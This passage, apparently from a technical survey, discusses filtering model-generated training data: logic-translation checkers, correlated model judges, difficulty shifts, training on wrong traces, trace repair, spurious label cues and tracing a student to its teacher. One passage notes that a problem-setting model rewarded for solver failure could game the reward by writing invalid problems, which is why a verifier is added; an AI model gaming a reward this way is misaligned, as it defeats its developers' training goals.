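∀x (Rabbit(x) → ∃y (Tortoise(y) ∧ Chases(x, y)))
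∃y (Tortoise(y) ∧ ∀x (Rabbit(x) → Chases(x, y)))
```

In the first formula, each rabbit may chase a different tortoise, while in the second they all chase the same one. FOL-Proof matches the formulas' predicate names with those in the teacher's translation, allowing for differences such as "saw" and "see", and uses the solver Z3 to test whether the translation is equivalent to either formula. If it is, FOL-Proof certifies the translation. It rejects a translation only after comparing it with every reading it can derive, and abstains if the search is incomplete or it can't handle the sentence.

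Clark and Katz compared the program with checks by three small language models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, again using correct translations and versions with one deliberate error. LongFaithCheck is their own benchmark of longer sentences. In each pair, the first number is the percentage of correct translations accepted and the second is the percentage of wrong ones rejected.

| Checker | ProofWriter | ProntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
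|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen as judge | 80.1 / 97.8 | 94.6 / 98.4 | 98.8 / 49.9 |
| Majority of three judges | 99.4 / 61.1 | 97.1 / 64.9 | 99.9 / 26.8 |
| Round trip | 90.3 / 22.0 | 94.2 / 16.0 | 0.9 / 98.8 |

These perfect scores apply to sentences the program can handle. When Clark and Katz ran it on all 8,049 distinct ProofWriter sentences with their correct formulas, it certified 77.8% and abstained on the rest. It covers statements about properties and two-place relations, with quantifiers, negation and some uses of "and", "or" and "if". It does not cover unrestricted relative clauses, pronouns that refer to earlier sentences, words such as "may" and "must", or quantifiers such as "most". It also doesn't treat synonyms as matches. Each new domain needs its own conventions, such as whether "the cat" is a constant or a predicate. Clark and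 Katz used a language model to help write these.

ProofFOL's sentences suit this method well, but FOLIO's are much harder for it. For suitable sentences, its main advantage over a theorem prover's verdict is that it checks each sentence separately, so it would expose a mistranslated premise that the proof never uses.

FOL-Proof also wrongly accepted a few translations that the three models had written themselves, 10 on LongFaithCheck and 42 on ProntoQA. It accepted "No rabbits are white" as the meaning of some sentences of the form "Some rabbits are not white", a reading that the grammar allows but people seldom intend. Clark and Katz suggest treating such cases as genuinely ambiguous, which would raise the program's accuracy on both benchmarks to 100%. In training data, these translations would still be errors, because the student would learn the unusual reading.

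The program can also help to repair translations. Of 500 rejected LongFaithCheck translations, 4.8% passed when the model simply tried again, up to three times. Giving the model a short diagnosis raised the pass rate to 22.8%, and showing it the formulas from the grammar raised the rate to 62.6%. In the last case the grammar has in effect supplied the answer, so a developer could train on its formula directly.

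### Votes and model judges

Where no exact check is available, developers can sample several answers from a model and keep the one that most samples agree on. Suppose each answer is simply right or wrong, and the samples are independent. If the model translates a sentence correctly 80% of the time, the majority of three samples is right 90% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If the model is right only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, a majority vote over three independent samples is right 35% of the time. With more samples, the vote's accuracy falls towards zero in this case, but rises towards 100% when the model is right more than half the time. Voting therefore removes occasional errors but reinforces a misreading that the model usually makes.

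Different models may correct one another's mistakes, but only if they are good enough at the task. In Clark and Katz's tests, a majority vote of three judges rejected 61% of the wrong ProofWriter translations, while Qwen alone rejected 98%. The other two judges accepted too many wrong translations and could outvote Qwen. Current models would probably do better than these three, which date from 2024, but a developer should still measure each judge's accuracy before including it in the vote.

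A high accuracy for each checker isn't enough either. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong translations, and an example must pass both. Out of 1,000 wrong translations, the first checker lets 100 through. If the second checker's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses 10% of those 100, so 10 survive, or 1%. If it misses 60 of the 100 because both checkers find the same errors hard to see, 6% survive. If both miss exactly the same translations, the second check removes nothing. In general,

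P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Two checkers can miss the same errors even when they have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose 80% of the errors are obvious and both checkers always catch them, while the other 20% are subtle and each checker misses half of them. Each checker then misses 10% of all errors. If their misses on the subtle errors are independent, both miss a quarter of those, which is 5% of all errors. If their misses were independent across all errors, both would miss only 1%. Developers can measure the overlap by running both checkers on the same set of known errors and counting how many both miss.

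### Shared mistakes and related judges

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

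These figures don't measure how often both models are wrong, so they can't replace the 60 in 100 in the example of the two checkers. They matter when developers accept an answer because two models agree on it. Suppose each model is right on 80% of the questions and both are wrong on 10%, which means both are right on 70%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer for 6% of the questions, and about 8% of the accepted answers are wrong. If their wrong answers were instead random choices among three wrong options, 4.5% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With the labels True, False and Unknown, there are only two wrong options, so even random mistakes would match half the time.

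Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own instead of the correct ones. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers they shared with the judge counted as correct. It underrated models more accurate than the judge, so a weak judge would reject some of a strong teacher's correct answers.

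A judge can also favour the style of a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate students on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. For each pair of teachers, the paper compared a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both. If a student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, the average is 50%, and the win rate under its own teacher is 20% above that average.

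This excess averaged 23.6% for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. It was 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and 2.8% when they came from older series. It was close to zero for the students of GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias doesn't appear in every pair. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, and rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits reduced the bias.

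These experiments ranked finished students and did not filter training data. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. A filter that relies on a judge's overall impression is more exposed to this bias, since the judge may reward the teacher's style as well as its content. Choosing a judge from another company reduces that risk, but the judge and teacher may still make the same mistakes.

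## Deciding how much to keep

A filter changes the mix of examples as well as their quality, because some kinds of example pass more often than others. Suppose type i makes up a share sᵢ of the generated data and passes the filter at a rate pᵢ. Its share of the kept data is

sᵢpᵢ / (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + …)

If 1,000 easy items pass at 90% and 1,000 hard items pass at 30%, the filter keeps 900 easy items and 300 hard ones, so hard items fall from 50% of the data to 25%. If the filter makes no mistakes, it also raises the share of correct examples from 60% to 100%. The student gains from the better answers but loses from seeing fewer hard items, and either effect can be larger.

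Filtering preserves the mix of examples only if every type passes at the same rate. An overall retention rate, such as ProofFOL's 70%, can't show whether the mix has changed, so developers need separate pass rates for long passages, rare constructions and each label.

The shift can be large. *DART-Math* (2024) examined MetaMathQA, a collection of model-generated mathematics solutions filtered by an answer check. The largest group of original problems was at the hardest of five difficulty levels. Yet more than half of those problems had no solution left in the collection, and that level supplied only 10.5% of the solutions.

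### Programs that failed their tests

In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how such a loss can affect a student. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, wrote Python solutions with reasoning traces for competitive programming questions. Some of the questions came from CodeContests, which includes test suites, so the team could separate the solutions that passed from those that failed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three versions of this data and tested the students on two programming benchmarks.

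| Training data | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

Only 34% of the solutions passed, and discarding the rest lowered the student's LiveCodeBench score by 7.1 points. Training on failing solutions also gave higher scores than training on an equal number of passing ones, by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench (about 15 of its 279 problems) but only 0.2 points on CodeContests.

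When Ahmad and colleagues sorted the solutions by difficulty, they found that the failing ones came from harder questions. They argue that a flawed attempt at a hard question can still teach the student something useful. This is plausible, because a program can fail by missing one case even when the analysis behind it is long and mostly sound.

However, the comparison doesn't separate correctness from difficulty. Harder questions tend to get longer traces, so the failing set probably contained more text, and the two sets may have covered different numbers of questions. The full set has three times as many examples as the passing set, so its lead reflects size as well as difficulty. The labels are also imperfect, because the team ran at most 50 tests per problem, although the average problem had 193 generated tests, and some wrong programs must have passed.

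The result shows that a filter can remove enough useful examples to leave the student worse off, but not that wrong programs are better teaching material than right ones. A cleaner experiment would test that by using only questions with both correct and incorrect solutions and taking one of each per question. Ahmad and colleagues favoured a wide range of questions over correct solutions in their final dataset of 736,712 Python examples.

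### Answer filters at equal size

The OpenThoughts project compared filters using training sets of equal size. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers and, for each filter, trained a student on 31,600 of the answers that remained. They compared these students with one trained on a random half of the answers. The scores below are for mathematics data, averaged over the project's eight benchmarks.

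| Filter | Examples | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 41.9 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 41.6 |
| Keep the shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1 |
| Remove answers not in English | 31,600 | 41.1 |
| Keep answers that a GPT model verified | 31,600 | 40.0 |
| Remove answers with long paragraphs | 31,600 | 38.0 |

The best filter for programming data was a text classifier that favoured answers resembling DeepSeek-R1's over answers resembling GPT-4o-mini's. For science data, the best filter kept the longest answers. Neither filter checks whether answers are correct, and neither clearly beat keeping everything.

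The GPT verification result is weaker evidence against correctness checks than it looks. If the verifier accepted easy answers more readily, the filtered set would contain a larger share of them, even when the final sets are equal in size. The verifier was also a language model, so it would have mistakenly removed some good answers along with the bad ones. An exact comparison with trusted answers might have worked better.

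An earlier study, *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022), shows how much size matters. The researchers had a version of GPT-3 explain its answers to multiple-choice questions about dates, and kept the explanations that led to the correct answer. When they read these, they found that 28% contained wrong reasoning. They therefore made a stricter set by hand, leaving out every explanation with a wrong or misleading step.

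Students trained on the stricter set did worse, by 5 to 11 points. But when Ho and colleagues cut the looser set to the same size, students trained on the stricter set did better, by 5 to 8 points. Correct reasoning helped, but not enough to make up for the lost examples. The task had only 258 training questions. If the teacher did as well on them as on the test questions, where it scored 74%, the answer check kept about 190 examples and the human check about 140. Losing 50 examples matters a lot when there are so few. The test also had only 111 questions, so a gap of 5 points is five or six answers.

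The group also got more data by asking the teacher for several explanations per question. With up to eight, the largest student's score on this task rose from 60.4% to 83.8%, higher than the teacher's. A developer with the resources to check more explanations could sample more and then filter strictly.

### Students trained on wrong reasoning

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran controlled tests that held the questions and the number of examples fixed. They used short traces that a program assembled by rule. One of their datasets, CoTemp QA, has questions about events that overlap in time, such as where else a person worked while employed at a university. A correct trace gives the relation between the events ("during") and quotes the relevant fact, while an incorrect trace gives another relation and quotes an irrelevant fact. Both are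 followed by the correct final answer.

The table shows the percentage of test questions each student answered correctly. MARCO consists of real search queries with passages from the web, and bAbI consists of simple artificial stories.

| Dataset | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
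| | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on correct traces gave better answers in four of the seven comparisons, and training on incorrect ones did in three. Correct traces beat training on answers alone only on MARCO, so in most of these tests the traces weren't improving the answers. Incorrect traces did make the student's own traces worse on CoTemp QA, where Qwen named the right relation 20% of the time after training on them and 47% after training on correct ones. That loss matters if people will read the steps or another program will use them, even when the answers are no less accurate.

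In these tests the final answer was always right. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained students on traces that ended in a wrong answer. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones, and trained separate students on each set. On five mathematics benchmarks, the students trained only on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces, and 94.7% of their improvement over the untrained models. On general knowledge, science and programming, the two groups' averages differed by about a point.

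Yu and colleagues conclude that these students mainly learn to break a problem into parts, link the steps and keep going over a long solution. Two further results support this. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on its training problems rose from about 13% to 34.6%, even though it was trained only on incorrect traces for them. Models also improved on new problems after training only on problems they could already solve.

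The sets match closely but not exactly. If the teacher solved a problem in 15 of 16 attempts, it supplied 15 correct traces and one incorrect trace. The incorrect set therefore leans towards harder problems, as it did in the programming study, and is also 16% larger. Both differences favour the incorrect traces, so the 97.7% may somewhat understate the harm done by wrong answers.

Incorrect traces helped more when there were fewer correct ones. A small student trained on 512 correct traces averaged 20.4% on the mathematics benchmarks. Adding five incorrect traces for each correct one raised this to 26.4%.

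### When filtering helps

Some filters do improve students. In the spreadsheet study by Singh and colleagues, training on accepted descriptions gave better results than training on the larger set of rejected ones in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the 2022 study, the more strictly filtered set gave better results once the sets were the same size. Checking can matter even more when developers train the generator to produce difficult problems.

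In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one model to set integrals and another to solve them. The setter earns a higher reward when the solver fails, so without a check it can earn that reward by writing invalid problems that nobody could solve. Lai and colleagues therefore made the setter supply a solution, which the program SymPy differentiates before comparing the result with the original expression. Only verified problems earn a reward or enter the solver's training data.

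After three rounds, the solver answered 51.0% of a set of competition integrals, up from 28.8%. R-Zero, a similar method without an independent verifier, reached 30.5%. Both methods use reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence of how much a filter helps in supervised fine-tuning. It does show why a generator that learns from its own success rate needs a check that is hard to exploit.

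Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what the student has to learn. A model with little practice in long mathematical reasoning can learn useful habits from a solution that ends in the wrong number. A model that translates sentences into logic or writes spreadsheet formulas has to get each symbol right. For such tasks, the mathematics results are a poor reason to keep examples that failed a check.

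The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. A teacher that always misreads "unless" gives the student a consistent wrong rule to learn, while scattered arithmetic errors don't. If only 2% of the outputs are wrong, a filter that also discards a third of the good ones is unlikely to be worthwhile. A noisier teacher strengthens the case for filtering, but even then filtering isn't always better. Two-thirds of the programs in OpenCodeReasoning failed their tests, and keeping them still helped.

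Many of the comparisons also mix up correctness, size and difficulty. A developer can separate them in a pilot with three training sets of equal size:

- examples that passed the filter;
- a random sample of all the generated examples;
- a sample of all the generated examples with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered set.

The gap between the filtered set and the unfiltered sample with the same difficulty mix measures the effect of correctness, and the gap between the two unfiltered samples measures the effect of the mix. If the filtered set does better than the sample with the same mix but worse than the random sample, filtering for correctness helps, and the developer should keep the filter but restore the hard examples.

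### Restoring the hard examples

The simplest way to restore them is to sample the hard items again. In the example at the start, each hard item passes 30% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which reaches 92% at n = 7. If the teacher made up to seven attempts at each item and stopped at the first success, the filtered set would have about 918 hard items and 900 easy ones. This would take about three attempts per hard item on average.

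Real items differ more than this, and some need far more attempts. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a schedule in which the model tries every problem twice, tries the unsolved ones ten more times, and then makes 100 attempts at any that remain. *DART-Math* found that models could eventually produce a correct answer to more than 99% of a set of test problems. But as Rao and colleagues showed, a pass after many failures is much more likely to be a false accept. Developers should therefore resample only if the check is strong enough to make a lucky pass unlikely, and a three-way verdict alone is not strong enough.

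A cap per problem avoids this risk because it removes surplus answers to easy problems instead of searching for more answers to hard ones. Suppose the teacher answers every problem 16 times. An easy problem yields about 14 passing answers and a hard one about five, so hard problems again supply 25% of the data. If the developer keeps at most four answers per problem, almost every easy problem reaches the limit, and an average of 3.6 answers is kept for each hard one. Hard problems then supply about 48% of the data. The cap makes the dataset smaller, and problems that the teacher never solves are still missing.

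Developers can also leave the data as it is and weight each kept example by 1 divided by the pass rate for its type. A hard example then counts 3.3 times and an easy one 1.1 times, which restores the original balance exactly. But a false accept among the hard examples also counts 3.3 times.

Sampling a few hard problems many times makes the data more repetitive, though this may do little harm. Yu and colleagues compared 500 problems with 128 attempts each against 16,000 problems with four attempts each, keeping only the correct solutions. Students trained on either set, or on mixtures in between, scored almost the same. In programming, by contrast, Ahmad and colleagues report that their largest gains came when they added new questions, after they had already sampled more solutions for about 4,500 hard ones. The dataset grew at every stage, so size may explain part of those gains.

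A developer can also select for difficulty before the teacher generates full answers. In *From Weeks to Hours*, the teacher first writes only 100 tokens per answer. The pipeline estimates difficulty from how badly a slightly altered copy of the student predicts those tokens, and drops the easier group of problems from each source. The teacher then extends the remaining answers to 1,000 tokens, and the pipeline groups them by similarity, takes a balanced sample and has the teacher finish only those. With 5,000 examples, the student matched one trained on 89,000 filtered examples from OpenThoughts, and with 7,500 its accuracy was 2.5% higher. None of the listed steps checks whether an answer is right. The pipeline also chooses the teacher, so the selection of problems may not explain the whole result.

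### Repairing failures

A failed example may need only a small correction. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CasualSynth*, tested such corrections on descriptions of medical records. A program draws the facts of each record from a statistical model of causes and effects, and a language model turns them into text. Another program extracts the facts from the text and compares them with the record. If the record gives a temperature of 39°C and the text reads "no fever", the language model receives that specific error and tries again, up to ten times.

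Without this feedback, the filter mostly removes unusual records, since a language model tends to replace surprising facts with typical ones. With Llama-3.1-70B, 82% of typical records but only 18% of atypical ones passed at the first attempt. After ten attempts, the rates were 99% and 88%. About a quarter of the records were atypical, judging by the overall first-attempt pass rate of 66%, so they would make up 7% of the kept data after one attempt and 23% after ten.

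A smaller 8-billion-parameter model improved from 5% to 58% on atypical records. Cheng and colleagues suggest sending a record to the 70-billion-parameter model after the small one has failed three times. This left 4.8% of the records without an acceptable text. They also log every record that never passes, so users can see what is missing. Without the check, the share of facts that matched the record fell from 99% to 45%. The study measured the texts but did not train students on them, so it can't show how much the recovered records would help a student.

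Mathematical reasoning is harder to repair, because a program usually can't identify which step went wrong. One option is to show the teacher the correct answer and have it revise its trace. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Corrected traces raised the average score of three small students from 51.6% to 52.5%, but the gain disappeared when the students had half as much room to reason at test time (52.8% against 52.7%). Students did worse when the teacher saw every answer from the start and only had to explain it, and *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites a controlled study with a similar finding. A teacher that knows the answer can write a justification that leaves out the reasoning needed to find it.

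Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, got a larger gain by repairing traces while the teacher was still writing them. The teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, served as a tutor with access to a reference solution. Their method, SPLICE, works as follows:

1. The teacher attempts the problem, and the tutor compares its solution with the reference.
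2. If the solution is wrong, the tutor finds the last paragraph of the trace that made useful progress and deletes everything after it.
3. The tutor adds a hint in the teacher's own style. The weakest hint names only the next goal, and the strongest carries out the one step where the teacher is stuck.
4. The teacher continues from the hint. For the first 200 tokens, the system blocks words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which the teacher would otherwise use to change course and ignore the hint.
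5. The cycle repeats, with stronger hints if the teacher makes no progress and weaker ones if it does. A trace enters the dataset only when several separate judgements by the tutor all accept the solution.

The deleted passages never reach the student, which sees one continuous solution. The method produced 2,130 accepted traces from 2,500 competition problems, and 768 of those traces needed no help. Mahdavi and colleagues trained the same student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on five versions of the data. They tested it on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on 45 olympiad proofs with 32 attempts at each.

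| Training data | Traces | AIME (%) | Mean proof score (0–7) | Proofs scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All original traces | 2,500 | 60.6 | 0.97 | 20 |
| Correct original traces only | 768 | 59.9 | 1.04 | 29 |
| All accepted SPLICE traces | 2,130 | 61.5 | 1.21 | 25 |
| Without defective traces | 2,009 | 64.4 | 1.15 | 41 |
| Also without excessive hints | 1,790 | 64.2 | 1.14 | 45 |

Discarding the failures cut the data by more than two-thirds and changed the AIME score very little. Repairing them and then removing defective traces raised the score by 3.9 points over the original traces (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 6.9). More data can't explain this gain, because the original set was larger. On proofs, the advantage over the correct original traces is less certain, because the interval for the difference in mean score runs from −0.01 to 0.23.

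Filtering clearly mattered here too, though the filter targeted faults in the repair process. Removing 121 traces, most of which the system had shortened badly, raised the number of high-scoring proofs from 25 to 41. Removing another 219 traces in which the teacher had made no progress despite receiving the strongest hints had little effect on the scores, but it raised the number of proof attempts the student finished without intervention from 820 to 927, out of 1,440. In both cases the rule targeted a known defect and removed few examples, unlike a correctness check that removes most of the hard problems.

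The method has its own selection effect, because 370 problems remained unsolved even with the strongest hints. It also needs a reference solution for every problem and a tutor stronger than the teacher, though the group has not tested how much weaker the tutor could be. Without such a tutor, a developer might keep the failed attempt in the trace and add a correction after it. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* cites evidence that training on collected corrections can fail when they address mistakes the student wouldn't make. The paper's method therefore keeps only corrections that start from a point the student could plausibly reach.

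Repair leaves traces of the repairer in the data. The hints made up less than 5% of SPLICE's training text, but a student trained on them wrote similar hints to itself in 30.5% of its proof attempts, while students trained without hints never did.

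## Finding the generator's habits in the data and in the student

Correct data can contain spurious patterns that are more harmful than SPLICE's hints. If the generator uses a certain word, length or predicate name mostly with one label, the student can learn that cue instead of the task.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements about short passages, 500 labelled True and 500 labelled False. It usually makes a False statement by adding "not" to a true one, so "not" appears in 80% of the False statements and 20% of the True ones. Every label is correct, but a student that answers False whenever it finds "not", and True otherwise, gets 800 of the 1,000 right without using the passages. On new statements in which "not" is equally common under both labels, it scores 50%. If the original proportions are reversed, it scores 20%.

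A student that writes formulas can pick up shortcuts as well. If nearly every plural noun in the training set appears in a general rule, such as "Rabbits have fur", the student may learn to write ∀ for every plural. It would then translate "Rabbits are in the garden" as a claim about all rabbits. A formal checker can't find this problem in the training set, because each formula there is correct.

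### Hiding part of the input

Developers can look for such cues by withholding information that the task requires. For statements about a passage, the test has four steps:

1. Split the data into a training part and a test part, keeping all the statements about one passage together.
2. Delete the passages, leaving only the statements and their labels.
3. Train a simple text classifier on the training part.
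4. Compare its accuracy on the test part with the share of the most common label.

Without the premises, "Bo has fur" could be True, False or Unknown, so the classifier shouldn't beat that share. If it does, something in the wording predicts the label.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to human-written data. In natural language inference, a system decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For the SNLI dataset, paid workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. A classifier given only the hypotheses got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it got about 53% right.

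The workers had fallen into habits, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artefacts. To contradict a caption, they often wrote that nobody was there or that somebody was sleeping. To write a sentence that followed from the caption, they chose general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which echo the example in their instructions. Length was also a cue, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral.

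Language models given the same task as the SNLI workers left stronger cues. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the workers' instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B, then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. BERT scored between 86% and 96% on the model-written data and 72% on SNLI. A much simpler classifier that used only ten words got more than 60% right on each model's data, but on SNLI it did barely better than always guessing the most common label. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 examples, usually to contradict a caption.

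Wrong labels can't explain this, because Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 examples from each dataset and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's. A perfect correctness filter would have removed only about 6% of GPT-4's examples and left nearly all of the "swimming" sentences. The three models date from 2023, and nobody had filtered their output for variety, so newer data may have weaker cues. Two of Llama's give-away words, "Someone" and "catch", came from the example in the prompt.

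Hiding the passage can't reveal a cue that depends on both parts of the input. In SNLI, for example, 8.8% of the hypotheses that follow from the caption use only words from that caption, compared with 0.2% of the others. Developers also can't simply delete every example that the classifier gets right. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing all the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, where it becomes a new cue.

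### Words that predict a label

To find out which words give the label away, developers can count how often each word occurs with each label. A plain ranking by percentage puts rare words at the top, since a word that occurs once always has a perfect association. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a statistical test that takes frequency into account:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

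Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p is the share of those examples with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carries no information. In the example with "not", n is 500, p is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.5, so z is 13.4.

When thousands of words are tested, some will look suspicious by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 1% by the 28,000 words they tested in SNLI, which puts the threshold for z at about 5. A word that occurs in 10 statements, 8 of them False, has a z of only 1.9, while a word that occurs in 10,000 statements, 53% of them False, has a z of 6 and passes, although it would rank far lower by percentage.

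Trained models use these associations. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as its entire input. The model assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with a high z than for words with a low z.

They treat any association between a single word and a label as spurious. This is too strict for some tasks, since "amazing" in a film review usually signals praise. The standard is reasonable for logical verdicts, because no single word in a statement shows whether the premises entail it.

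Their analysis also explains how a filter can create a cue. Suppose "unless" occurs equally often in True and False items, and the filter rejects a fraction r of the True ones but none of the False ones. The share of False among the surviving items with "unless" is then

1 / (2 − r)

which reaches 80% when r is 0.75. Gardner and colleagues derived this formula for the biases of human annotators, but it applies just as well to a label check. If a teacher's translations of "unless" always lead the prover to return Unknown, the check keeps only the items labelled Unknown, and the word becomes a perfect sign of that label. Generating more data with the same teacher and filter doesn't help, since the share stays the same however many examples there are.

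### Comparing the data with human data

Some habits are unrelated to any label and can be seen only by comparing the generated text with human writing. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) had GPT-3.5 write fact-checking claims from the evidence texts of four datasets, and questions with answers from the texts of four others. People had already written claims and questions for the same texts, so the generated and human versions could be compared fairly.

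The model's questions and answers were longer than the human ones, but its claims were about the same length. The model also copied more from the evidence text than people did, which Ashok and May measured by taking each item's highest word overlap with any one sentence of the evidence. A student trained on such claims could learn to treat shared wording as a sign that a claim is true, and then fail when the evidence is rephrased.

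The generated and original data differed most in their mix of labels. When the prompt didn't specify a label, 90% of the claims GPT-3.5 wrote were True, compared with 33% to 60% in the original datasets. Ashok and May corrected this by naming the required label in each prompt.

Generated data can differ from human data without being faulty. For example, people took most of their questions from the beginning of the text, while the model used the whole text.

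### Tracing text to the model that wrote it

Comparing length and overlap finds only the habits that somebody thought to measure. A classifier trained to distinguish the teacher's text from human text can find others, provided that both texts were written for the same inputs. A classifier trained on ProofFOL and FOLIO would mostly learn to separate them by topic, because ProofFOL is about furry, green people and FOLIO is about universities. A fair test would have the teacher translate FOLIO's sentences and train the classifier to distinguish the teacher's formulas from the human ones. Accuracy well above 50% shows that the teacher has recognisable habits. Developers can then test whether any of the features with the largest weights is associated with a label.

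Such classifiers can also tell one model from another. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five 2024 chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). Their classifier identified the source of new answers correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then altered the texts and retrained the classifier on each altered version.

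| What the classifier receives | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 97.1 |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1 |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4 |
| Chinese translation by another model | 91.8 |
| One-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1 |
| Letters in random order | 39.1 |

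A classifier can tell which model wrote most of the answers from word choice alone. GPT-4o tends to use "certainly" and "such as", and Claude "according to" and "based on". But the classifier still works when the answers are paraphrased or translated, so the differences must lie partly in what the models mention and in how much detail. Rewriting a teacher's output with another model is therefore a weak remedy, and the rewriter may add its own habits. Asking the models for plain text or short answers barely helped either. In a test with four smaller models, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4% with plain text and 93.0% with short answers.

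### The teacher's mark in the student

Students inherit these marks. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same Qwen model, one on answers from Llama and one on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two students apart 98.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned two different models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy on that pair fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In these tests, the style of the training data affected the students' output more than the choice of model did.

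Naming an unknown student's teacher is harder. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2 students on the outputs of five possible teachers. Neither measures of word similarity nor the probability that each teacher assigned to the student's text reliably identified the right teacher. Sequences of four word classes, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb, worked better. A classifier based on common sequences was right 51% to 71% of the time on seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. Counts of words and short phrases came close, though, and did slightly better on one dataset.

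Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got far better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They give both versions a text by a candidate teacher and calculate

score = average loss per token before training − average loss per token after training

The candidate whose texts have the highest score is the likely teacher. Suppose a student's loss falls from 1.20 to 0.90 on candidate A's texts, and from 0.80 to 0.75 on candidate B's. The final loss is lower for B because its texts are easier to predict, but A is more likely to be the teacher because the drop in loss, which is the score, is 0.30 for A and only 0.05 for B.

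With four candidate teachers, this method identified the right one for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues had trained for the purpose. With ten candidates, it did so for all seven publicly released models known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, the teacher's influence was detectable after 32 training examples. When only R1's final answers were available, without its reasoning traces, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven. It also did poorly when an unusual prompt had changed the teacher's style, and when the teacher might not be among the candidates.

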